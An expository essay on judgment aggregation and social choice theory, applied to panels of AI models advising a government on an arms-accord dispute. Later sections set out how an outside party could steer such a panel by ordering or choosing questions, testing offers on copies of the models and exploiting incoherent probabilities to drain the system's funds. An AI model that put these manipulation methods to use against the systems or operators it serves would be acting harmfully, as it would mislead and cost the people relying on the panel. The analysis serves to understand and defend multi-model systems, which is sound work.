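Systematicity combines two demands. The first, *independence*, is that the group's judgment on an issue depends only on the members' judgments on that issue. The second is that the group uses the same formula for every issue. A government might have reason to drop the second demand if, for example, it wants all three models to agree before it accuses a neighbour of a breach but accepts a majority for a statement about launchers. Most of the later theorems therefore require independence but not a single formula.

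For the three questions about the arms accord, this is enough to avoid the impossibility, because the unanimity rule from the previous section (yes only if all three models answer yes, otherwise no) meets the remaining conditions.

The escape doesn't survive a small change in the questions, though. Let the government add a fourth one:

- s: launchers moved, and the accord permits this.

Here "permits" means only "doesn't forbid". Suppose all three models accept p, that launchers moved. A and C also accept r, that the accord forbids this, but B rejects it. The panel accepts p because all three models do, and rejects r because B does. These answers imply s, that launchers moved and the accord permits it. But only B accepts s, so the panel rejects it and contradicts itself again.

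Changing the formula for s, for example by making one yes enough, can't repair this unless the panel always follows the same model. This follows from a theorem that List credits mainly to Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman. It applies to issue sets that are *totally blocked*, meaning that any proposition in the set can be reached from any other through a chain of inferences, each of which may use further propositions from the set as premises. With only p, r and q on the list, a denial leads only to more denials, so the set isn't totally blocked. Once s is added, a no to r together with a yes to p leads to a yes to s, and every proposition can be reached from every other. (The theorem has one more technical condition, which both versions of the arms accord meet.) Any rule for a totally blocked issue set that meets universal domain, collective rationality and independence, and accepts whatever position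 all the members share, is a dictatorship.

So the unanimity rule happened to be safe for those three questions. A panel that has to answer many connected questions, in whatever form its users ask them, can't count on the rule being safe.

One reason to keep independence is that without it a member can sometimes shift the group's answer to one question by misreporting its view on another. But Mongin's objection to systematicity also applies to independence. If p and r are the reasons for q, a group that ignores its members' views on p and r when it settles q discards the most relevant information it has.

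Mongin also shows that limiting independence to the basic propositions doesn't always help. Suppose a panel votes separately only on logically unconnected propositions, like p and r, and can settle compound ones some other way. For certain sets of issues, the impossibility returns if the panel must also respect every unanimous judgment on the compound propositions. Mongin blames the unanimity requirement. In the pay cut example, the workers all reject the cut, but one thinks the danger is small, another thinks the guard won't work, and the third can't spare the money. He calls such agreement spurious, since the members reach the same conclusion for reasons that the others reject. That seems a good reason not to treat a unanimous vote by three models as automatically decisive, though it would be odd for a government to announce a breach when every model it consulted had denied one.

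### Numbers have the same problem

The questions so far have all been yes-or-no, but many panels produce numbers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the theory to judgments of any kind and mention combining inputs from several AI agents as one application. In their main example, three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year). Everyone agrees that GDP equals productivity per worker times the number of workers.

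| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP estimate (billion euros) | Productivity × employment (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's numbers obey the equation. The medians miss it by 144 billion euros and the averages by about 74 billion.

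The median fails because a different expert can be in the middle on each question. Expert 3 has the middle estimate for productivity and employment, but Expert 1 has it for GDP. The average fails because the average of several products isn't generally the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether experts with high estimates of one quantity tend to have high estimates of the other. Here the covariance is negative (Expert 2 has the lowest productivity estimate and by far the highest employment estimate), so the average GDP estimate is below the product of the other two averages.

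Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 shows that the problem goes well beyond medians and averages. It has six conditions. Universality, collective rationality and anonymity are the same as before, with estimates in place of yes-or-no judgments. *Issuewise independence* means that the group's estimate of a quantity depends only on the members' estimates of that quantity. *Pairwise neutrality* means that if the group splits between two complete sets of estimates and one side prevails, the same side would also prevail if the two sides swapped sets. *Reinforcement monotonicity* means that if a member switches to the position the group already holds, the group keeps that position.

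No rule meets all six if the problem connects three or more quantities in a way that doesn't reduce to connections between pairs. The GDP example has such a connection, because a productivity of 106, an employment of 26 and a GDP of 2,900 can't all be right, although any two of them can.

The median meets all the conditions except collective rationality. Averaging fails both that condition and reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose half the members say 10 and the other half say 20, so the average is 15. If a member who said 10 switches to 15, the average goes up, even though the member has only come to agree with the group. This failure leaves room for partial solutions. A geometric mean (multiply the three estimates and take the cube root) would always satisfy the GDP equation. But it would fail if the experts also had to estimate a sum, such as total employment in two regions, for which the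 ordinary average works.

Panels of AI judges could easily run into this. Suppose three judges each mark a report out of ten for accuracy and for clarity, then add the two marks. One gives 2 and 8, one gives 8 and 2, and one gives 7 and 7, so their totals are 10, 10 and 14. The median marks are 7 for accuracy, 7 for clarity and 10 overall. The overall median looks like an addition error, because 7 and 7 make 14, but every judge added correctly.

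Dietrich and List also describe conditions under which contradictions become unlikely as the group grows. If the members judge independently, are all equally reliable, and are each more likely than not to be right on every question, then the median becomes more accurate as the group gets larger. (For yes-or-no questions, taking the median is the same as majority voting.) The chance of a contradiction falls towards zero because a large enough group is almost certain to find the truth, and the truth is consistent. Dietrich and List themselves call these assumptions very unrealistic.

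The condition "on every question" is stronger than it might seem. Suppose the launchers did move and the accord does forbid it. Each model has a 60% chance of getting p right and, independently, a 60% chance of getting r right. It accepts q only if it gets both right, which happens 36% of the time. In a large panel, majorities will almost certainly accept p and r but reject q, and adding more models of this quality makes the contradiction more certain.

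### Does a group have to be consistent?

All of this assumes that a contradiction is a serious fault in a group. List and Pettit consider two ways in which a group might give up on consistency. It could accept everything a majority accepts, plus everything that follows from it. The arms panel would then accept that there was a breach, because p and r imply it, and also deny it, because a majority does. Or the panel could accept only what a majority accepts and draw no conclusions from it. It would then avoid stating both q and "not q", but only until somebody asks it to combine p and r. List and Pettit think such judgments are too irrational to guide action.

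This may be a little hasty. If the government only wants to know whether to retaliate, "no breach" is enough, and it can ignore the rest. The inconsistency causes trouble in later decisions, such as whether to lodge a protest about the launchers under that clause of the accord. The panel's answers on p and r suggest that the government should, but its answer on q suggests that it shouldn't. List also reports a different argument from Pettit, that a group has to be consistent if others are to be able to contest its decisions and ask for reasons. The neighbour can't argue with a panel that accepts every premise of the case but denies the conclusion.

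Philosophers have doubted that even individual people must always be consistent, because of the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. It seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, since the chance is 99.9%, and the same goes for every other ticket. It is also reasonable to believe that some ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true, yet it is hard to see which one a sensible person should drop. In the similar preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains at least one error.

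In *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, Briggs, Cariani and colleagues draw on such cases to replace consistency with a weaker standard of coherence for beliefs. They explain that the standard doctrinal paradox no longer arises if groups need only meet this weaker standard.

One can get a feeling for how this might work by counting mistakes. Suppose we object to a set of judgments only if some other set never makes more mistakes, whatever the facts turn out to be, and sometimes makes fewer. Here are three positions on p, r and q, in that order, with the number of mistakes each would contain:

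| What is true | yes, yes, no (the panel) | no, no, yes | yes, no, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and r | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only p | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only r | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The position "no, no, yes" fails this test, because "yes, no, no" is never worse and is better when only p is true. The panel's position passes, because a rival would have to make at most one mistake in each of the first three rows, and no other combination of answers does. The lottery beliefs also pass, since they contain exactly one mistake whichever ticket wins, and any rival set contains more in some cases. By this standard, the arms panel's contradictory answers are not a bad summary of the evidence.

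According to the abstract of a 2013 talk at Rutgers on the same work, the four philosophers also prove a new impossibility result, which shows that more complex versions of the doctrinal paradox arise even under their weaker standard.

The arms panel's contradiction also involves only three propositions, so the lottery is a weak excuse for it, though a good one for contradictions spread over hundreds of statements that are each almost certain. In an inconsistent set at least one proposition is false whatever the facts are, so the propositions' chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. In the lottery, that total is spread over 1,001 propositions, and each is still at least 99.9% likely to be true. With only three propositions, at least one can be no more than two-thirds likely. If the panel wanted to be 70% sure of everything it told the neighbour, it could never assert p, r and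 "not q" together.

The lottery player also knows how confident she is. She believes that her ticket will lose, but because she is only 99.9% confident, she wouldn't stake her house on it to win a penny. A panel that outputs only yes or no has no such number to use when deciding whether to accept a deal.

Hedden argues in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that a group's beliefs should depend on the group's evidence and not on what its members believe, so the impossibility theorems don't apply. For the arms panel, this would mean looking directly at the photographs and the treaty text instead of counting votes. This is an attractive account of what the panel ought to believe, but something has to assess the evidence, and if three models do so and disagree, the government still has to combine their answers.

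Whether a group should be consistent probably depends on the group. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran suggests that the usual arguments for coherence apply to any collection of agents that share a value and can coordinate their actions to pursue it. Three strangers in a queue don't meet either condition, so nobody needs to reconcile their opinions. The models in the arms panel work for one government, which publishes their answers as a single statement and could have used a program to compare the answers first. By Easwaran's test, the panel has about as much reason to be consistent as a single person does.

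## Majority cycles and control of the agenda

The government in the arms case may want more from its panel than findings of fact. Suppose the neighbouring state makes three offers to settle the dispute, x, y and z, and the models rank them from best to worst:

- Model A: x, y, z
- Model B: y, z, x
- Model C: z, x, y

A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. Each model's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. This is a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

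Now suppose the panel votes on two offers at a time, and the winner meets the remaining one. If it starts with x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If it starts with y and z, y wins and then loses to x. If it starts with x and z, z wins and then loses to y. The offer introduced last wins every time, so whoever chooses the order also chooses the result, without lying to any of the models or changing their minds. (Someone who trades with the panel may even be able to charge it for each step around the circle.)

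At least the winner here is always some model's favourite. With four offers, the result can be worse. Let the three models rank offers a, b, c and d like this:

- First model: b, a, d, c
- Second model: c, b, a, d
- Third model: d, c, b, a

The agenda setter starts with b against c, and c wins by two votes to one. Then d beats c and a beats d, both by two to one. The panel accepts a, although all three models prefer b. They never vote between these two offers, because b is eliminated before a comes up.

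### Arrow's theorem

Replacing majority voting with another way of combining rankings can avoid cycles, but only by giving up some other desirable property, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns every possible profile of consistent, complete rankings into one consistent, complete ranking for the group. Suppose the rule also respects unanimity, so that if every member ranks x above y, the group does too. Finally, suppose it satisfies independence, which for rankings means that the group's order of x and y depends only on how the members order those two. Arrow showed that any such rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the group's ranking always copies that of one particular member.

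Most voting methods that avoid cycles do so by giving up independence. For example, a panel could give each offer 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last place. With the rankings above, b gets 6 points, c gets 5, d gets 4 and a gets 3. This ranking is consistent and puts b well above a. But if the panel had considered only b and c, c would have won by two votes to one. An agenda setter who prefers b can therefore help it by adding a and d, although neither has a chance of winning.

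Majority cycles are closely related to the discursive dilemma. One can treat a ranking as a set of yes-or-no judgments, one for each pair of options. The three models with offers x, y and z then look like this:

| | x is better than y | y is better than z | z is better than x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | no |
| Model B | no | yes | yes |
| Model C | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

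Any two of these propositions can be true together, but all three can't, because "better than" is transitive. They form a minimally inconsistent set of three, like p, r and "not q" in the arms case, so a majority cycle is a discursive dilemma about comparisons. People usually think of preferences as desires, not as beliefs about which option is objectively better, as the economist Franz Dietrich notes in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2016), but the mathematics is the same either way.

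The link also makes Arrow's theorem a special case of one of the later results on judgment aggregation that require independence instead of systematicity. Comparisons between three or more options are totally blocked in the sense of the last section (for example, "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z" once we add "y is better than z"), so only dictatorships satisfy the theorem's conditions.

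### McKelvey's theorem

Offers often come as packages of numbers, and then there are far more than four of them. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied what an agenda setter can achieve in such cases. His assumptions were roughly these:

- Each option is a point in a space with at least two dimensions.
- Each member has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it.
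- The members vote honestly on two options at a time, and the majority wins.
- No option is an equilibrium, meaning one that no other option can defeat.

Under these assumptions, the majority's preferences contain a cycle that covers the whole space, as the online guide *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains. An agenda setter can start at any point and reach any other through a long enough series of votes.

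This is easier to believe with an example. Let a package consist of the number of launchers that the neighbour may keep in the zone and the number of inspections per year. Model A thinks that 20 launchers and 20 inspections would be ideal, B would like 30 and 20, and C would like 20 and 30. The panel has provisionally accepted 23 launchers and 23 inspections, which is fairly close to what all of them want. The neighbour now proposes changes, one at a time:

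| Vote | Launchers | Inspections | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 23 | 23 | |
| 1 | 18 | 23 | A, C |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | A, B |
| 3 | 31 | 31 | B, C |
| 4 | 10 | 31 | A, C |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | A, B |
| 6 | 39 | 39 | B, C |
| 7 | 39 | 10 | A, B |

One can check each vote by measuring distances. In the third, for example, the old package is about 12.2 from B's ideal and the new one about 11.0, and the distances are the same for C. After seven votes the panel has accepted 39 launchers and only 10 inspections, which all three models rank far below the package they started with.

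A package and its mirror image across the line between two models' ideal points are equally far from both models. The neighbour can therefore move the package almost to its mirror image, but slightly closer to both models, and they will accept it. The third model may end up much worse off. By repeating this with each pair in turn, the neighbour pushes the package further and further out. Once it is far enough away, a majority will accept almost any nearer package, including the one the neighbour wanted.

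The result depends on there being no equilibrium, which is usually the case. If packages differed in only one respect, such as the number of launchers, the median model's ideal package would defeat every other. With two or more dimensions, an equilibrium requires a special arrangement, such as ideal points that balance exactly around a central member. The result depends less on the assumption about distances. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends it to almost any preferences that vary continuously, as long as no two members' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey also points out that an agenda can lead to options that everyone likes less than some alternative, as happened to the panel.

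A committee can block this route by restricting which proposals can be put to a vote. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time. In the example, the members' median preference is 20 for both launchers and inspections, so the panel would settle on 20 of each, whichever it voted on first. B and C would both prefer 24 of each, so the result is stable only because the rules prevent a vote on that package.

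### Members who look ahead

So far the members have voted for whichever of the two options they prefer, without considering later votes. Suppose instead that the three models with offers a, b, c and d know the agenda and each other's rankings, so they can reason backwards from the last vote. In that vote a will meet the survivor of the earlier votes, and a will beat d but lose to b or c. If d wins the second vote, the final outcome will therefore be a. All three models prefer b to a, and a majority prefers c to a, so d will lose the second vote to whichever of the two it meets. The first vote therefore decides between b and c, and c wins, although the same agenda led to a when the models voted without foresight.

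One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Here b covers a, because b beats a and also beats d, the only offer that a beats. The options that nothing covers, here b, c and d, form the *uncovered set*. Nicholas Miller showed more generally in 1980 that when members look ahead and each vote sets the current winner against a new option, the result is always in the uncovered set.

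For packages of numbers, the uncovered set tends to lie near the middle of the members' ideal points. A later theorem of McKelvey's, from 1986, shows that it lies within four radii of the centre of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that meets every line with at least half of the ideal points on or to each side of it. For three members, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. In the launcher example its radius is about 2.9, so the uncovered set lies within 11.7 of its centre. The package that the neighbour extracted is 20.6 from the centre, so models with foresight would never have ended up there.

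The yolk also limits how far an agenda setter can control members who don't look ahead. A majority voting honestly will never accept a package that is further from the yolk's centre than the current one by more than twice the yolk's radius. The agenda setter therefore needs many successive votes to move the outcome far from the centre, while moving it back is easier. In larger groups the yolk is often small compared with the spread of opinion.

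Still, foresight doesn't remove the agenda setter's power. In the original cycle, the uncovered set contains all three offers. If x meets y and the winner meets z, x would lose to z in the second vote, so models that look ahead treat the first vote as a choice between z and y, and y wins. An agenda setter who wants y only has to introduce z last instead of y.

A typical panel of models is also unlikely to look ahead. The program usually sends each model one comparison and asks which option is better, without telling it what the next comparison will be or how the other models vote. This is close to the honest, short-sighted voting that McKelvey assumed in 1976.

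### Agenda control in practice

Real agenda setters have managed something similar. The economists Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to vote on which aircraft to buy. They designed an agenda meant to lead the club to the fleet they preferred, and the club chose that fleet. A single meeting proves little, since the members might have chosen the same aircraft anyway.

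Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tested in the laboratory whether the agenda alone can change what a committee chooses. They paid committee members according to which option the committee chose, so they knew everyone's preferences. The agenda divided the options into two groups, the committee voted to discard one group, and this was repeated until one option was left. The experimenters changed how the agenda divided the options but kept the payments fixed, which isolated the agenda's effect. They concluded that within a range of circumstances one can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they didn't know how wide that range was.

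The experiments severely restricted conversation among the members, a limit that the follow-up *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) acknowledges. Members who can talk might notice how the agenda is influencing their votes and agree to vote against it. The restriction is realistic for a panel of models, because most such voting panels don't let their members talk at all.

Later experiments suggest that people have defences besides communication. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals, sometimes in an order that a chair had chosen. Members traded votes by supporting each other's projects in turn, even when the chair had arranged the order in her own favour. They punished such chairs only weakly, partly because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

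### The order of questions

Control of the agenda gives the same kind of power over judgments. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, imagines a group that considers connected propositions one by one. If its earlier decisions imply an answer, the group accepts that answer. Otherwise it votes. List calls this rule "priority to the past". Courts bound by precedent are supposed to work this way, and so are governments that want to keep their promises.

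In the arms case, majorities accept p (launchers moved) and r (the accord forbids this) but reject q (there was a breach). Suppose the panel votes on two of these and deduces the third:

| Settled by vote | Deduced | What the panel announces |
|---|---|---|
| p yes, r yes | q yes | The launchers moved, the accord forbids it, and there was a breach. |
| p yes, q no | r no | The launchers moved, but the accord allows it. |
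| r yes, q no | p no | The accord forbids it, but no launchers moved. |

The same nine answers produce three different verdicts, depending on the order of the questions. Each verdict is consistent and overrules only the majority on the last question. The verdicts match the positions of models A, B and C respectively, so an official who chooses the order is in effect choosing which model to believe, and can still say that the panel voted.

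In a vote between offers, an agenda setter wants her favourite to come last, because its strongest rival will already have been eliminated. But when earlier decisions bind later ones, she wants the question she cares about to come early, before the answers to other questions can settle it.

List proved that the order in which propositions are considered can change a group's answer on a proposition from yes to no exactly when the group's initial majority judgments contain an inconsistency that bears on that proposition. The result also applies to a single agent, so a model inclined to accept several statements that can't all be true can be led to opposite conclusions by two series of valid steps. List also showed that if a group has to answer every question, no formula that counts members equally and treats every proposition the same way avoids the problem for every combination of members'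 judgments.

In his example of a government, the order of votes can lead to a policy that every minister opposes. Three ministers vote on more spending for education, health care and defence, and on a tax increase, which they all agree is necessary if all three kinds of spending go up. Each minister wants to raise two of the three and opposes the tax increase. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase, then accepts more spending on education and health care, and has to reject more spending on defence. If it votes on taxes last, it has already accepted all three spending increases, so it must raise taxes.

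### The choice of questions

An agenda setter may not need to control the order at all. In Dietrich's main example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. He takes that question off the list and puts two others on it:

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (taken off the list) | yes | no | no | no |
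| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The board now says that the economy will grow and that growth brings inflation, so it has committed itself to rising prices. Member 2 accepts that growth brings inflation because she expects no growth, which makes the statement trivially true. The board never contradicts itself in public, because it never votes on whether prices will rise. Someone who wants the arms panel to find a breach could likewise ask it only about the launchers and the clause.

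Dietrich asks which aggregation rules are immune to this. The first requirement is independence. If the panel's answer on the launchers depended on its members' views about other questions, someone could reverse it by adding or removing those questions. The second is that the panel must respect every agreement among its members, including implicit agreement on questions nobody asked. Suppose the government asks three unconnected factual questions, and each model answers no to a different one and yes to the other two. The majority then answers yes to all three. These answers are consistent, but they imply that all three statements are true, when every model would have said no if asked whether they all were.

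Dietrich shows that the second requirement is equivalent to the panel always adopting the complete position of one of its members, although which member may vary from case to case. If independence is also required, it must be the same member every time. The only exceptions are lists with at most two questions and lists in which every question is a threshold on one scale, such as whether at least ten, twenty or thirty launchers moved. This assumes that the panel's answers are always consistent and complete. So for almost any list of questions, some form of this manipulation is possible unless one model decides everything.

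Dietrich leaves open whether the agenda setter is a member of the group or an outsider. In most multi-model systems, the agenda setter is the user, an outsider who decides what to ask and how to phrase it.

### How often cycles occur

How much this matters depends partly on how often cycles occur. If three models each rank three offers at random, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings. Twelve of them (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Six produce the cycle in the first example, and six produce its reverse. For very large groups, the figure rises to 8.8%. It also increases with the number of options. With ten options and many random voters, almost half of the time no option beats every other by majority.

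A panel of three models ranking three offers can produce a cycle only if each model has a different favourite, because a favourite shared by two models beats both other offers. Three copies of one model will therefore produce few cycles if they usually agree on the best offer.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied the preferences of people who rate language models' answers. Developers commonly use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Scores can't form a cycle, so no reward model can match majority preferences that do. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that a cycle occurs in about 6% of all possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings of three answers.

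They also proved that with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds even when some answers are better than others, in the sense that raters are more likely to rank them near the top. But the proof assumes that the answers' quality stays within fixed bounds, so as answers are added, more and more of them are nearly equally good. It isn't surprising that three raters' rankings of hundreds of similar answers contain a cycle somewhere. A cycle also needn't involve the best answer. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so a panel looking only for the best answer could ignore the cycle.

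However, the probability of such an overall winner also falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make an overall winner about ten times less likely. These theorems assume random rankings, so they give little information about how often real raters disagree in this way.

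Counts from real elections are generally lower, but they vary a lot. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, collected studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25, about 9%. This may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle. Plassmann and Tideman (2014) took 883 three-candidate contests from ranked ballots of the British Electoral Reform Society and found cycles in only 0.7%. Cycles do occur among large numbers of voters, for example in a Danish poll about preferred prime ministers (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) and in a 2021 Minneapolis city council election.

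### Are cycles harmless?

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that cycles and manipulation are common enough to make the "will of the people" meaningless. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that Riker's historical cases don't hold up. Riker believed, for instance, that there was a cycle among the candidates in the US presidential election of 1860. But the ballots recorded only first choices, so Riker had to guess the rest of each voter's ranking, and Mackie thinks the cycle disappears under more plausible guesses.

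Mackie also objects to the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. People who share a culture and discuss politics tend to have similar or at least similarly structured preferences, and a small departure from randomness makes cycles much rarer in a large electorate. He expects the cycles that do occur to involve options that are about equally popular, so it doesn't matter much which one wins.

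Mackie seems to be right that cycles are rare in ordinary elections, though there is little solid evidence that discussion is the reason. His argument is weaker for a panel of three models. A slight general preference for one candidate will almost certainly decide an election with a million voters, but it won't reliably show up in three votes. The claim that cycles are harmless fails in the four-offer example, where the panel accepted an offer that every model ranked below offer b.

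The counts also come from elections in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody chose the candidates to create a cycle. A state negotiating with the panel, however, writes its own offers. If it can find out how the models rank them, perhaps by running copies of the same models, it can test thousands of packages privately and present only those that form a useful cycle. Even if only one set of three offers in a hundred produces a cycle, that is enough for a state that can keep searching.

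## When inconsistency leads to a sure loss

A majority cycle lets the neighbouring state control the result by setting the order of the votes. If the panel will pay a little for each change that a majority prefers, the neighbour can also take the panel's money.

### Money pumps

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a story about one person. In 1955 a university offers a new professor a choice of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Her original contract is for the full professorship. She prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by only $500, but she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. A corrupt dean charges her $20 to swap her contract for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and another $20 to return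 to the full one. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. A *money pump* is a series of trades like this, each of which the trader accepts, that returns her to where she started with less money.

A panel of models can be pumped even if no model has circular preferences like the professor's. Take the three offers x, y and z from the last section, where majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Suppose each model thinks its favourite offer is worth 10 million euros to the government, its second choice 5 million and its last choice nothing. The government has provisionally accepted x, and the neighbour charges 1 million for each change.

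| Change | In favour | Against | Fees so far (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to z | B, C | A | 1 |
| z to y | A, B | C | 2 |
| y to x | A, C | B | 3 |

The government has x again and has lost 3 million. All three models would have rejected this outcome if the neighbour had proposed it in one step. The neighbour could have charged almost 5 million each time, because the two models that vote for each change estimate that it is worth 5 million. The third model estimates a loss of 10 million, so the estimated gains and losses cancel out. A majority vote doesn't take this into account because it only counts how many models are in favour.

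### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* does the same with probabilities. It is a set of bets, each accepted as fair, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should be willing to pay up to 0.60 euros for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that Bruno de Finetti, one of the two inventors of the Dutch book argument, went further and identified degrees of belief with such prices. He called degrees of belief incoherent if they allow a Dutch book, and they allow one exactly when they violate the axioms of probability.

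*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If one of the two parties is certain to win, an opponent can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 0.60 that pays 1 if that party wins. The opponent takes in 1.20 and pays out 1 whichever party wins.

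In a group, the two numbers can come from different members. Suppose a model that specialises in satellite images assigns a 60% probability to the launchers being gone by 1 March, and a model that specialises in diplomacy assigns 60% to their still being there. Each model is coherent, because it assigns 40% to the other outcome. But if both can trade with the government's money, an opponent can sell the first model a ticket on the launchers leaving and the second a ticket on their staying, for 0.60 each. The opponent again takes in 1.20 and pays out 1, so the government loses 0.20 whether the launchers leave or stay.

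The same method works against any two members who assign different probabilities to the same event, as Pettigrew notes in *Should we agree?* (2022), citing papers from 1981 and 1991. The members needn't have considered the same question. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 60% to launchers having moved (p), and another, asked only about the breach (q), assigns a probability of 80% to that. The opponent buys a ticket on p from the first model for 0.60 and sells a ticket on q to the second for 0.80. There can't be a breach unless launchers moved, so whenever the opponent has to pay out on q, it collects on p. It makes at least 0.20, and 1.20 if the launchers moved but the accord allows it. Routing systems are especially open to this because each specialist answers only its own question, so no two answers visibly conflict.

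Pettigrew gives a geometric proof that, in general, such bets exist exactly when no single set of coherent probabilities matches what every member thinks. In the example with two tickets at 0.60, the prices form the point (0.6, 0.6). The tickets will be worth either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent prices lie on the straight line between those points, where the two prices add up to 1. The quoted prices add up to 1.2, so their point is off that line. Whenever a point lies outside the region that the possible outcomes span, one can draw a flat boundary between the point and the region. The direction at right angles to this boundary gives the number of each ticket to trade, which here means selling one of each.

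This assumes that an opponent can trade with each model separately, so it does not apply to every system whose models disagree. This matters because disagreement is part of the reason for using several models. If the system combines their probabilities and quotes one price per question, the opponent can only exploit incoherence among those prices.

### Bets on hats

The image model and the diplomacy model have different opinions. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) tried to construct a Dutch book against a group that had nothing wrong with it. Its three members share a fund and want only to increase it. They start with the same probabilities and trust each other's reasoning. In the dark, each puts on a hat whose colour, black or white, depends on the toss of a fair coin. When the lights go on, each can see the other two hats but not her own.

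The three hats are not all the same colour in six of the eight possible combinations, so in the dark everyone thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the colours are mixed. A bookie sells the group a ticket that pays $4 if they are mixed, for the fair price of $3. After the lights go on, he offers to buy the ticket back for $2. At least one person always sees two hats of the same colour. For her the chance is now 1/2, since it depends only on her own hat, so $2 seems fair to her. If she sells, the group has lost $1 whatever colours the hats are.

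Bovens and Rabinowicz show that someone who sees two matching hats has a good reason not to sell. Call her Alice, and suppose that anyone who sees two matching hats volunteers to sell. If the colours are mixed, Alice is the only volunteer, and selling costs the group $2. If all three hats match, Barbara and Carol volunteer too, and the group makes $2 without her. Alice's offer can therefore only do harm. If all three reason this way, nobody sells, and the group misses the gain when the hats match. But a plan to volunteer whenever one sees matching hats isn't stable, because each of them would do better to drop out while the others stuck to it. Since a plan on which nobody volunteers is stable, the bookie can't rely on finding a seller.

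The price also shows this. If the bookie picks a volunteer at random, he is certain to pick Alice if the colours are mixed but has only a one in three chance of picking her if all the hats match. Given that he picks her, the chance of mixed colours is 3/4. The fair price is then $3, which is what the group paid for its ticket, so the bookie makes no profit.

So Alice thinks the chance is 1/2 but rightly refuses to bet at those odds. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that we can't identify degrees of belief with betting odds, because the odds someone should accept can depend on what others in the group would do. An outsider therefore can't simply infer a group's beliefs from its odds. But this argument doesn't protect every group from a sure loss. David Christensen had earlier described a husband and wife who assign different probabilities to the same thing. A bookie can sell a bet to one and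 buy it from the other at a lower price. Since only one of them would take each side, neither has a reason like Alice's to refuse.

A typical multi-model system might well lose the dollar. Alice avoids the loss by thinking about what Barbara and Carol would do. A program that asks each model for a probability and then trades at that price skips this step, and so it equates beliefs with betting odds, an assumption that Bovens and Rabinowicz reject.

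### What an opponent needs

An opponent needs five things to make a profit in these ways:

- It can predict the system's positions, or discover them before it commits itself.
- It can put the questions separately.
- The system ignores earlier deals when it considers a new one.
- The deals bind.
- The system acts on its positions, for example by paying or trading.

Critics of Dutch book arguments have long objected that no bookie both knows our degrees of belief and can force us to bet, as Christensen (1996) mentions in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. An opponent of a multi-model system is often in a better position than a bookie facing a person. It may be able to test its offers on copies of the same models, and it doesn't need to if the system publishes its prices. Secret instructions and random variation make the system's answers harder to predict, but the opponent loses little when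 an attempt fails, because the system just declines the trade. Nobody can force the system to bet, but an operator who sets it up to trade has already agreed to some bets.

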